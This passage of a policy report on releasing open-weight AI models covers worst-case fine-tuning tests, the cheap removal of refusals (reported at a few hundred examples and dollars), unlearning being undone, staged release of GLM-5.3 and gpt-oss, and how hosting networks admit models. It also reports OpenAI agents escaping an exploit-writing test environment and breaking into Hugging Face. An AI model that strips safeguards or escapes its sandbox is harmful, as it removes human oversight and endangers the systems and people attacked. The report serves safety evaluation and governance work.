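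OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss if someone builds such software in 2027. Before releasing a model, a developer can at best test it with the strongest tools available and leave a margin for later ones. The size of that margin is a guess. The extra methods OpenAI tried in 2025, such as having the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. But that result covers only 2025 methods, and the low scores are for one model. By October 2026, as the previous section described, Epoch AI had gotten another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to write working exploits for Firefox.

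### The safety gap

OpenAI's method takes a lot of money and a training system that few others have. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method. Its free software, from the research organisation FAR.AI, removes a model's refusals in several ways and tests the model before and after. The researchers call the difference in results the safety gap.

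They could not measure dangerous help directly. No suitable set of realistic questions with expert answers existed, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They multiply two simpler measures instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. These questions are related to weapons but harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The researchers had another model write 283 of these questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. They published no answers.

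"The Safety Gap Toolkit" reports tests of ten models from two families, Meta's Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. It widened as the models got larger. In the Llama family, further training on only 51 examples was enough to produce the gap.

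A made-up example shows why size matters. Suppose a small model answers 30% of the benchmark questions correctly and a large one answers 70%. Suppose also that both comply with 10% of dangerous requests as published, and with 95% once someone has removed their refusals.

| | Accuracy | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 0.03 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
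| Large model | 70% | 0.07 | 0.665 | 0.595 |

The two models look almost equally safe as published. Removing their refusals makes a bigger difference to the larger model, because it has more knowledge that the refusals were hiding.

Guessing inflates the measure at the lower end. Each question has four possible answers, and the software always records one, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right. Most of the small model's 0.285 is therefore luck. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the gaps in the example become about 0.06 and 0.51. Guessing therefore doesn't account for the finding about size, and a corrected measure would probably show a steeper rise.

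More seriously, answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through an attack. The toolkit also removes safeguards without trying to add new abilities, something OpenAI did try in biology, so the score after removal can be well below the worst case. It can't remove safeguards from compressed models or from models too large for a single eight-GPU server, which excludes some of the models that most need testing. It is still a useful first check for a host or a small developer, since a high score is reason for concern.

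Given the finding on size, Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the safety gap before training and consider it when deciding how large to make the model and how much to invest in safety training.

### A model that refused nothing

A model without safeguards has no safety gap, however capable it is, so a small gap does not mean that a model is safe. GLM-5.2 seems to have almost no safeguards on some tasks. The Next Web reports that it refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI judged its ability to be a few months behind that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

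Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. For a closed model, such refusals at least show what an ordinary customer would get. If an open model refused as consistently, the evaluator would still not know how well it could hack with its safeguards removed, which is what the test needs to measure.

The Next Web doesn't report the scores or the number of tasks, or say whether SaferAI used Z.ai's API or ran the weights itself. If SaferAI used the API, any filters on Z.ai's service also let every request through. If it ran the weights, the result covers only the model. Either way, people who download GLM-5.2 have few refusals to remove for tasks like these. The scores are still a lower bound on what the model could do, because further training could improve its abilities.

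Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Its stated position changed considerably later in 2026, when it co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. That framework describes worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step for open-weight release and recommends giving auditors full access to the weights.

Most developers fall far short of that standard. Dombrowski and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta reported evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a short safety test of Qwen-2.5, apparently without trying to remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. In a broader review for RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers still rely on evaluations designed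 for closed models. They propose four "proportional evaluation" practices, PE1 to PE4, to account for the risks that open weights add. They then checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026.

Only one family met all four practices, and most met none. Developers that fall short of a new standard may still have done some useful testing, so the review doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. But a host choosing among open-weight models will usually lack the evidence that Paskov and colleagues consider necessary. A gate that required all four practices from the start would have excluded nearly every family they reviewed.

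### Tamper resistance as a condition of release

A model could pass a worst-case test either because it isn't dangerous enough without its safeguards or because removing them takes too much effort. OpenAI relied on the first reason for gpt-oss. Researchers call the second tamper resistance.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting models into three tiers, with tighter access as capability rises. Within a tier, a model gets the widest access allowed if its safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning and it meets the other safety requirements. If testers show they can remove the safeguards, the model gets the tier's narrowest access or moves provisionally to a stricter tier until the developer produces better evidence.

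That gives developers a reason to build stronger safeguards, but "survive" has to be defined with a number. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. A sensible criterion would therefore be that a competent team fails to remove the safeguard after spending a stated amount of money and time.

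Safeguards have to be hard to remove even for the most determined attacker, because one team that succeeds can publish its altered copy for everyone else. A safeguard that would stop 99% of attackers working alone may therefore stop them only until the other 1% share their work.

Refusal training is the weakest of the current safeguards. It changes whether a model answers but leaves the underlying knowledge largely intact. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. According to Toh and Jain, this takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars. Their evidence comes mostly from older models such as Llama 2, but OpenAI's near-0% refusal rate shows that gpt-oss still had the problem.

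"Unlearning" is meant to go further and remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. According to Tse and colleagues, these techniques have tended to hide the knowledge instead. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject restored the knowledge. A plausible explanation, from Casper and colleagues, is that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

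### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering documents out of the training data before pretraining, which significantly reduced what the models knew about biological risks. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues discuss this work, and the two papers share several authors.

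Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added safeguards after training, and that they do no worse on unrelated tasks. An attacker has to find the knowledge missing from a filtered model and teach it, which requires data and expertise, whereas a model trained to refuse already has the knowledge and only has to be made to use it.

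OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. To test the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two performed about equally.

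The comparison is weak evidence against filtering as such, because OpenAI halved the data instead of removing it, and a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on additional biology texts, but they didn't test that either. The comparison does show that a developer has to measure the effect of reducing a category of data before claiming a safety benefit.

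Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works best when developers remove data on an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics, and it does little to give a model lasting habits, such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering for hacking remains an unsolved problem because attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge. Filtering out both would remove many of the defensive uses that people cite in favour of open models.

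A training-data filter also has to work across many languages, and bigger models may need stricter filters because they learn more from each document. The developer may not discover that a filter failed until an expensive training run has finished.

Tse and colleagues warn that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool or a document. In OpenAI's study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Evaluators should therefore test filtered models with web access, since an attacker would provide it.

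A gate doesn't need a separate rule for filtering, because a filter that worked will lower the model's score in a worst-case test, and the developer deserves no credit for one that didn't. Tamper resistance is harder to verify, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which small changes in training settings defeated supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards, and Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. For now, a gate can reasonably treat a lack of tamper resistance as a reason for more caution, but not treat its presence as a reason to approve a model that would be too dangerous without its safeguards.

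### When nobody tests the copy

An evaluation covers one set of weights, but people go on to use many others. Toh and Jain argue that with open weights, it is normal for someone to modify a model that passed its developer's tests and publish a copy that would have failed them, and for others to start using that copy before anyone tests it. They expect the difference between the weights that were tested and the weights in use to grow with each generation of copies.

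A worst-case evaluation covers modified copies in advance, which a test of the published version does not, as long as the modifications stay within the budget that the testers assumed. In an invented example, the highest score allowed on a test of dangerous biology skills is 60. Model A scores 15 as published and 50 after its developer's most determined fine-tuning, so it passes.

| Copy of A | Score | Did the worst-case test cover it? |
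|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist removes the refusals | 45 | Yes, the developer tried this and more |
| A charity fine-tunes A to answer in another language, which weakens its refusals by accident | 30 | Yes for its abilities, but a host can no longer rely on its refusals |
| A biology company retrains A on years of its own laboratory data | 65 | No, the developer had neither the data nor the budget |
| Someone connects A to new agent software | Unknown | Only if the developer tested comparable software |

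The hobbyist's copy is the least worrying for the gate, although it looks the most alarming, because the developer has already accounted for it. The company's copy is harder to deal with. The company may have legitimate aims and may even publish the model with A's refusals intact, but it has no obvious reason to test for weapons skills. The developer of A may not know that the copy exists, and its published result for A makes the copy look safer than the evidence justifies.

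A pass should apply to a specific set of weights, and to modified copies only if the changes stay within the limits of the worst-case test. Developers therefore need to publish the test's budget, kinds of data, tools and highest score. OpenAI published most of this for gpt-oss, but without the "High" thresholds, a host can't easily work out how far below them the model scored.

Testing every copy in full would be unrealistic. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of them copies of far fewer originals, and few hosts could pay for an evaluation like OpenAI's. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers retest only the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A host could apply the same list to copies. A compressed version of A would need a quick check of its refusals. A version trained on laboratory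 data would need the biology tests again, but probably not the hacking tests.

This matters more the closer A came to the limit. If its worst-case score had been 20 instead of 50, even a much-improved copy would probably stay below 60, and hosts could accept most copies without further testing. Because A scored 50, a host that can't test a biology-trained copy should decline to serve it. That rule works only if the host knows what the copy came from and how its maker changed it (see the section on checking which model an operator is running). A maker could avoid the test by leaving that information out.

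## Staged release and graded access

A developer with doubts about a model has options between publishing the weights and keeping them private. In a staged release, access widens over time, and the developer decides before each step whether to proceed. With graded access, different people get different access at the same time. For instance, a security firm might use a version that helps write exploits while ordinary customers use one that refuses. A developer can combine the two. A simpler option is to delay publication and give no outsiders access in the meantime. This leaves time for more tests, but the developer won't learn how outsiders would use the model.

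### From GPT-2 to the LLaMA leak

OpenAI made staged release well known with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published a larger version in May, a still larger one in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Each step was irreversible, but OpenAI could watch how people used a weaker model before it released a stronger one. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

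In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on that release, described a range of ways to release a model. Toh and Jain summarise her "gradient" as running from fully closed models through gradual release, hosted access and downloadable weights to full openness. The developer gives up some control with each step towards openness.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta could choose whom it gave the weights to, but it couldn't stop those recipients from sharing copies.

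The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 recipients and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is illustrative, but a sizeable research community will have many recipients.

### What a developer can learn at each step

A full staged release has five steps, though developers often skip some of them.

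| Step | What it can reveal | What the developer can still reverse | Evidence that should permit the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Dangerous abilities, including after fine-tuning | Nearly everything, unless the model escapes its test environment or someone steals the weights | A worst-case result below the developer's limit, for a stated budget |
| Vetted testers | Abilities and faults that the developer missed | Testers' access, if the model stays on the developer's servers | Outsiders reproduce the main results, and the developer has dealt with what they found |
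| API | How large numbers of people use and attack the model | Access, safeguards and the model itself, but not what customers have already done with it | A new worst-case test that includes the attacks seen so far |
| Download for approved users | How people alter the model and run it on their own hardware | Future approvals only | A judgement that the risk would be acceptable if the weights leaked |
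| Public weights | Uses that nobody anticipated | Nothing | None, as this is the last step |

Internal use carries some risk too. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing. Although OpenAI could switch the agents off, doing so couldn't undo the intrusion.

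At the second step, the developer can use its own machines to give auditors the full access that Tse and colleagues recommend, so the auditors can examine the weights without taking a copy.

The API step produces the most data, but that data is easy to misread. Customers use the model with its refusals and the provider's filters in place, and the provider can close their accounts. A month without serious misuse may mean only that the safeguards worked, or that attackers preferred an unmonitored service. In either case, the developer still doesn't know what people would do with the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the purpose of staged deployment is to find unexpected uses and change the plans for safeguards and release in response. For an open-weight model, that means using the jailbreaks and agent software seen on the API in another round of malicious fine-tuning.

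Hugging Face lets developers require approval for downloads. On a demonstration page called *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, visitors log in and review the conditions, and someone checks each request by hand before granting access. This gives the developer a list of recipients, which may discourage careless sharing. But because LLaMA's weights leaked despite similar restrictions, a developer should approve the first download only if it could accept the weights becoming public the following week.

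### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after further safety work. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows the long first stage, and states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai hadn't expected the model to become so much better at exploiting them.

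| Cyber test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed, out of 869, with the shorter time budget | 29 | 105 | 181 |

Z.ai produced the GLM figures itself. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by training the model further. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so the worst case for that model was far above its score as released, at least for an attacker with Z.ai's skills and computing power. Delaying GLM-5.3 kept the result of that training from people who couldn't do it themselves.

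ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Z.ai's Chinese partners as Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together with Z.ai, they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, experts reviewed the findings and rated 1,097 medium to high severity. Z.ai had disclosed 53 publicly by launch day and kept the rest under embargo while it notified the projects. This is good evidence that the model can help defenders, but it doesn't show what an attacker could gain by fine-tuning the weights.

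Accounts differ on who had access to GLM-5.3 and when. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, write that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before wider access and the API followed. They give no dates for the partners' work. Axios reported on launch day that only selected partners had access. But My Big Plunge reports that the model was available through Z.ai's coding products and API ecosystem from the start, and DeepLearning.AI lists subscriptions from $18 a month. A likely explanation comes from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which says Z.ai reserved the "sensitive exploit features" for vetted partners and added safeguards against malicious requests for everyone else. If so, Z.ai used graded access within a staged release.

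Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days before the deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. None of the accounts mentions an approved-download step. With the weights, Z.ai published a licence and unusually detailed notes on its benchmark methods. The *GLM-5.3* model card has no results from the safety evaluation that delayed the release, so outsiders can't tell what Z.ai found or whether it changed the model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people modified and used the model.

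People started making copies at once. By 2 September, noze counted 94,403 downloads of the original and 74,544 of one set of compressed versions. The *GLM-5.3* page later listed 37 quantized and 3 fine-tuned versions, and 410,074 downloads in a month. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits, described earlier, followed in October.

According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had already released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of the main model were still pending. People had been using Flash on OpenRouter and elsewhere under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as the main model. The model card gives no cyber scores for Flash. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking ability, delaying the main model's weights achieved less than it seems to have.

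Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote its risk framework jointly with Z.ai, was quoted by eWeek as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He leads a competitor, but his warning is consistent with Z.ai's scores. DeepLearning.AI suggests the alarm may be excessive, because Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks in US and UK tests, while the best closed models, without safeguards, did so on 20 tasks on average. That is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3.

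### OpenAI's delay and early access for hosts

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests and said he didn't know how long they would take. OpenAI released the weights 25 days later. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written during the wait, said the postponement might set a precedent for testing open-weight models before release. It also noted that the decision was voluntary and relied on OpenAI's own framework, with no external oversight. METR's review of the method, described in the previous section, partly addressed that criticism.

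OpenAI's delay gave the public no access in the meantime, whereas Z.ai let customers use GLM-5.3 while they waited. But OpenAI's approach was better in that it set no new date, so the tests could in principle have taken as long as necessary. Z.ai could also have delayed its release if the results were bad, but announcing an approximate date along with the evaluation made that more embarrassing.

The companies that hosted gpt-oss from launch needed time to prepare, so some of them presumably had the weights early. That period would be a good time for hosts to run their own checks, such as whether the version they plan to serve still refuses the requests that the original refused. But every host with an early copy could leak it, and a host that has promised to be ready on launch day has little incentive to report problems.

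The GLM-5.3 licence requires some hosts to pass a security review by the developer, Z.ai, before any commercial use. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, quotes the clause, which applies to companies that offer inference or fine-tuning as a service and have revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $10 billion in any 12 months. According to noze, the clause exempts businesses that only relay requests to other hosts, and Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without it. This is a form of graded access, but company size is a poor proxy for risk. The review covers the biggest cloud providers, which are probably the hosts best able to check their customers, but not small hosts that do no checks.

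### Three schemes for deciding who gets access

Z.ai and OpenAI each designed their own process. Three proposals set out more general rules.

| | When the weights can be public | Middle options | Strictest option | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk zones (Tse and colleagues) | Green: the risk is acceptable even from altered copies | Yellow: restricted or staged release, or an API while the developer evaluates | Red: no release until re-evaluation | Mainly the developer |
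| *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues) | There is credible evidence that the risks can be managed | Download for verified researchers, or a sandbox | Nobody outside gets access | Developers, using standards from AI safety institutes |
| MAIAM (Toh and Jain) | Tier 1, and some of Tier 2 | Tier 2: registration and identity checks, with gated or hosted access where needed | Tier 3: vetted organisations only, never public weights | Regulators or independent bodies |

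Tse and colleagues place a model in a zone by weighing the threshold dimensions described earlier. Yellow is the most awkward zone for an open-weight model. In their earlier framework for AI models in general, developers handled yellow-zone risks mostly with identity checks, filters and controls on deployment. These measures depend on the developer controlling access, which it can no longer do once the weights are published. In practice, then, the developer of a yellow-zone model has to withhold the weights until it can justify green, or never publish them. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses by hosts, repositories and others in the wider ecosystem.

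Özcan and colleagues take the idea of a verified download from medicine, where databases such as the UK Biobank give data only to trusted researchers who meet security standards. Another of their options is a sandbox, which lets people experiment with a model without getting the raw weights. They acknowledge that someone has to pay for and monitor these arrangements, and that some future models may be too capable for any safe form of openness.

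Toh and Jain have the most mechanical rule. An assessor assigns a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the model's field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of the four becomes the model's tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a model towards Tier 3 even if its other abilities suggest Tier 2. Good safeguards can widen access to a model within its tier, but they can't move the model to a lower tier.

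### One model under all three

A hypothetical model, M, writes exploits about as well as the best open-weight models and can work unattended for hours. It has little knowledge of biology, and anyone can remove its refusals for $200.

In the zone system, M is red if its skills cross one of the framework's red lines for cyber offence. Otherwise it is probably yellow. Its refusals have almost no effect on its zone, because users could remove them once the weights were published. The developer can offer M through an API and to vetted security teams but should keep the weights private. M could become green later if defences improved enough or if the developer found a way to remove the dangerous skills.

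*Beyond the Binary* would allow a verified download if M exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value. Özcan and colleagues leave open how to choose between a verified download and a sandbox. The sandbox is the safer choice here because M has weak tamper resistance, and a leaked copy could be made fully usable for $200.

Suppose an assessor using MAIAM rates a model, M, 2 for capability, domain and use, but 3 for autonomy. The highest rating determines the tier, so M belongs in Tier 3 and its weights stay private. The developer might try to lower the autonomy rating to 2 by releasing M without agent software. Because M's safeguards are removable, it would then either fall into Tier 2 with the narrowest access allowed there or provisionally stay in Tier 3. But people who download a model can add agent software themselves, so an assessor should rate the autonomy of downloadable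 weights with the best such software attached.

All three schemes would keep M's weights from the public today, but they differ on whether the weights could be released later. Tse and colleagues would allow publication once society can absorb the risk, whereas Toh and Jain would not allow it while M remains in Tier 3.

M resembles GLM-5.3 in several ways. CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, built on the same base model, allowed it to help develop exploits. Toh and Jain's rules would probably have kept GLM-5.3 in Tier 3. Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable channel.

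### Split, locked and incomplete models

Some techniques would let people run a model on their own hardware while the developer keeps some control. In split inference, the developer publishes some of the model's layers (its successive blocks of computation) and keeps the others on a server. The user's machine runs the published layers and exchanges intermediate results with the server for each token. The developer can refuse or end service, as with an API.

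This makes the model slower. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the user gets at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the hardware, and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes over eight minutes. The server may also be able to reconstruct part of the user's text from the intermediate results, which weakens the privacy benefit. An attacker can also record many exchanges and use them to train replacements for the missing layers. Keeping more layers on the server makes that harder but also makes the arrangement more like an ordinary API.

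Hardware locking puts the whole encrypted model on the user's machine. The chip identifies itself to a key server, receives a key and decrypts the weights in a sealed area that the owner can't read. If the keys expire, the developer can effectively withdraw the model, which it can't do with ordinary weights. Özcan and colleagues describe a related method, Deep-Lock, which encrypts the parameters so that only authorised users can modify the model. Tse and colleagues consider such methods promising but note that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-scale model.

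A chip running a locked model still has to work with decrypted weights. An attacker who extracts them from one machine has an ordinary copy that runs anywhere, so the lock has to hold on every machine. Locking also removes much of what people value in open weights, since researchers can't freely inspect or fine-tune a locked model.

A developer could instead train selected capabilities into separate modules and withhold those modules from the release. Tse and colleagues mention early work on this method, but researchers have shown it only at small scale. Hacking would be as difficult to handle this way as it is with data filtering.

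None of these techniques yet removes the need to decide whether to publish a model like M. Split inference is the easiest to build, but a developer who wants that much control can already serve the model through an API.

### Whether staging only postpones the release

If every staged release ends with public weights, staging only delays attackers. Someone who wanted GLM-5.3 without its safeguards on 14 August could have it on 25 August, and Z.ai cannot take the weights back if a problem is discovered later.

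The usual reply is that the earlier steps give the developer information and give defenders time. The information helps only if it can change the decision to release. If an API stage revealed an unexpected ability, for example, the developer might be able to retrain the model or withhold the weights. This requires the developer to decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and preferably to publish those criteria. Z.ai may have had such criteria, but its model card doesn't include any.

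Eleven days is also short for an outside evaluation. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. A similar assessment of GLM-5.3 would have finished well after the weights were public, though it would fit within the US government's 30-day review (see the section on legal duties).

Z.ai's 11-day wait gave defenders useful but limited time. At launch, 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities were disclosed, leaving 2,383. Dealing with all of them in 11 days would have meant about 217 a day, compared with about 26 a day over the 90 days that software makers commonly get to fix a reported flaw before the finder publishes it. Some projects may have fixed their flaws privately during the embargo, so the number still open on 25 August was probably lower. The wait added roughly 5% to 9% to the time defenders already had from the lag, which AISI estimated at four to seven months.

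It also matters who gets full access before the weights are released. Z.ai's named partners could use all of the model's abilities during that time, and Axios reports that Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source maintainers. A hospital or small software company outside those programmes had only the restricted service. If the safeguards blocked its request, as had happened to Hugging Face with closed models, it had to wait for the weights, which attackers could get on the same day.

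A developer can make graded access permanent instead of using it only to postpone full release. According to DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Those companies can still close an account or withdraw a model. Permanent restriction hurts people who need the weights themselves, including defenders with data they can't send to anyone else. For a model like M, the restriction seems worth accepting at least until outside testers have finished and software makers have had time to fix the flaws the model can find.

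## How a network with no central controller can choose its models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, hosts decide whether to offer the model to other people. At a cloud company, a few employees make that decision. A permissionless network lets anyone supply hardware, so it needs some other way to choose. Five such networks use different methods, and none of their published admission rules requires a test for dangerous capabilities.

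### How five networks admit models

Chutes' staff control its public catalogue, which includes GLM-5.3. Chutes promises that its team "works around the clock" to add new models, but doesn't mention a safety check. TAO Daily reports that Chutes plans to remove unprofitable models and that those unable to run in trusted execution environments will also be dropped. Customers can bypass the catalogue by renting a "private chute", where they pay for the GPU time and deploy any model they like, according to TAO Daily's *Excerpts from Subnet 64’s Chutes & Answers AMA*.

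Petals is a volunteer network in which each machine holds a small part of a model. According to the Petals instructions, operators choose the model by naming it in the command that starts the server. To host Llama 2, they must also request the weights from Meta, which gives Meta some control over whether they can host it. Petals tells users to follow the model's licence.

AI Horde's volunteers generate images and text for other people and earn "kudos", which move their own requests up the queue. AI Horde keeps an approved list of image models that identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Only trusted users with a "customizer" role may offer other image models. Volunteers can offer unlisted text models but earn far fewer kudos for them. Moderators can suspend volunteers who misbehave.

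Someone proposes a change to these lists, an approver accepts it, and an approver applies it. AI Horde's *Submit Models via the API* describes this as a two-person process that the server doesn't enforce, so one approver can propose and approve their own change. The sample entry gives the model's name, base model, description and file hash, and whether the model is meant for sexual content, but includes no test results.

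AI Horde always screens the images its models produce for illegal content, using prompt analysis, image recognition and human review. Screening would work less well for hacking, because attackers and defenders can use the same exploit code. On Chutes, the machine's owner can't see the output, so any check would have to run inside the sealed hardware or on the customer's side.

Akash is a marketplace where providers rent out computers and customers bring their own software. Akash Network's Content Moderation working group first met in December 2022 to give providers more control over what runs on their machines. Murty (2024), in *Provider Content Moderation*, proposed a shared database of offensive applications, organised by region, which each provider could edit. The proposal's stated aim is to protect providers' brands, and it is still a draft, due for completion at the end of 2026. Akash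 Network also launched a managed service, AkashML, with three models and a button for requesting more, so the people who run the service decide what it offers.

Gonka, a blockchain network, has the most formal rules. Its *FAQ* states that only hosts can vote and that holding the network's coin, GNK, gives no vote. A host's voting weight depends on how much of its computing work the network has verified. According to Gonka's *Proposals*, only 20% of that weight counts automatically, and the host must lock up coins as collateral to use the rest.

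Anyone with a governance key can propose a model by depositing 500 GNK. Gonka's *Transactions & Governance* specifies a 48-hour vote in which at least 25% of the voting weight must take part and more than half must vote yes. If turnout is 25% and nobody abstains, hosts with a little over 12.5% of the total weight can admit a model. A large enough minority can veto it. Proposers must write a short summary and link to a full description, but Gonka's instructions don't require safety evidence.

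Hosts that decline to run an approved model lose some of their weight, which determines both their income and their votes. Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC* puts the loss at about 5% if a host delegates its part in checking the model's work to someone else, about 10% if it refuses to delegate, and up to 15% if it does nothing. The penalties are meant to keep enough hosts checking one another's work, but a host that refuses a model on safety grounds would also earn less and have less influence over the next decision. Hosts can refuse without penalty only while the network is finding out whether enough of them want a new model. According to Gonka's *Kimi K2.6 Bootstrap*, hosts that openly refused Kimi K2.6 at that stage lost nothing, whereas those that did not respond lost 15%.

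### Seven possible rules

These networks already use or plan several of the available rules, and a network can combine them.

| Rule | How it works | Who can capture it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own choice | Each host decides for itself | Whoever sets the hosts' pay | One willing host is enough |
| Shared blocklist | Hosts refuse the models on a common list | Its maintainers, or a competitor who gets an entry added | New and altered models aren't on it |
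| Approved list | Hosts serve only the models on a common list | The approvers | It keeps out harmless models that nobody has reviewed |
| Token-weighted vote | People vote in proportion to the tokens they hold | Anyone who buys enough tokens | Few people vote, and many of them profit from popular models |
| Signed reports | Outside evaluators sign their results, and hosts choose whom to trust | Whoever pays the evaluators | Hosts choose the most lenient evaluator |
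| Waiting period | Hosts wait a fixed time after publication | Whoever can grant exceptions | Nobody tests the model in the meantime |
| Software default | The standard program refuses certain models unless the operator changes a setting | The program's maintainers | Operators change the setting |

Blocklists and approved lists both make mistakes because models are so easy to alter. Changing a single weight gives the file a new hash that is on neither list, so a blocklist lets the altered copy through and an approved list keeps it out. Names are even less reliable than hashes because anyone can give a file any name. AI Horde's text workers still earn more for a model whose name exactly matches one on the list.

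A blocklist's effect depends on which hosts adopt it. On the social network Mastodon, each administrator sets the rules for one server and can block other servers. Kleppmann (2021), in *Decentralised content moderation*, noted that 10% of the servers had almost half the users. If a hosting network is that concentrated, a few large hosts can make a blocklist effective, but anyone who wants to capture the list needs to persuade only a few people.

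Hosts may lose money by blocking too much. On the storage network ar.io, the owner of each gateway, a machine that delivers stored files, chooses what it blocks. The network's guide *Content Moderation* warns that overly restrictive policies may make a gateway less likely to receive rewards.

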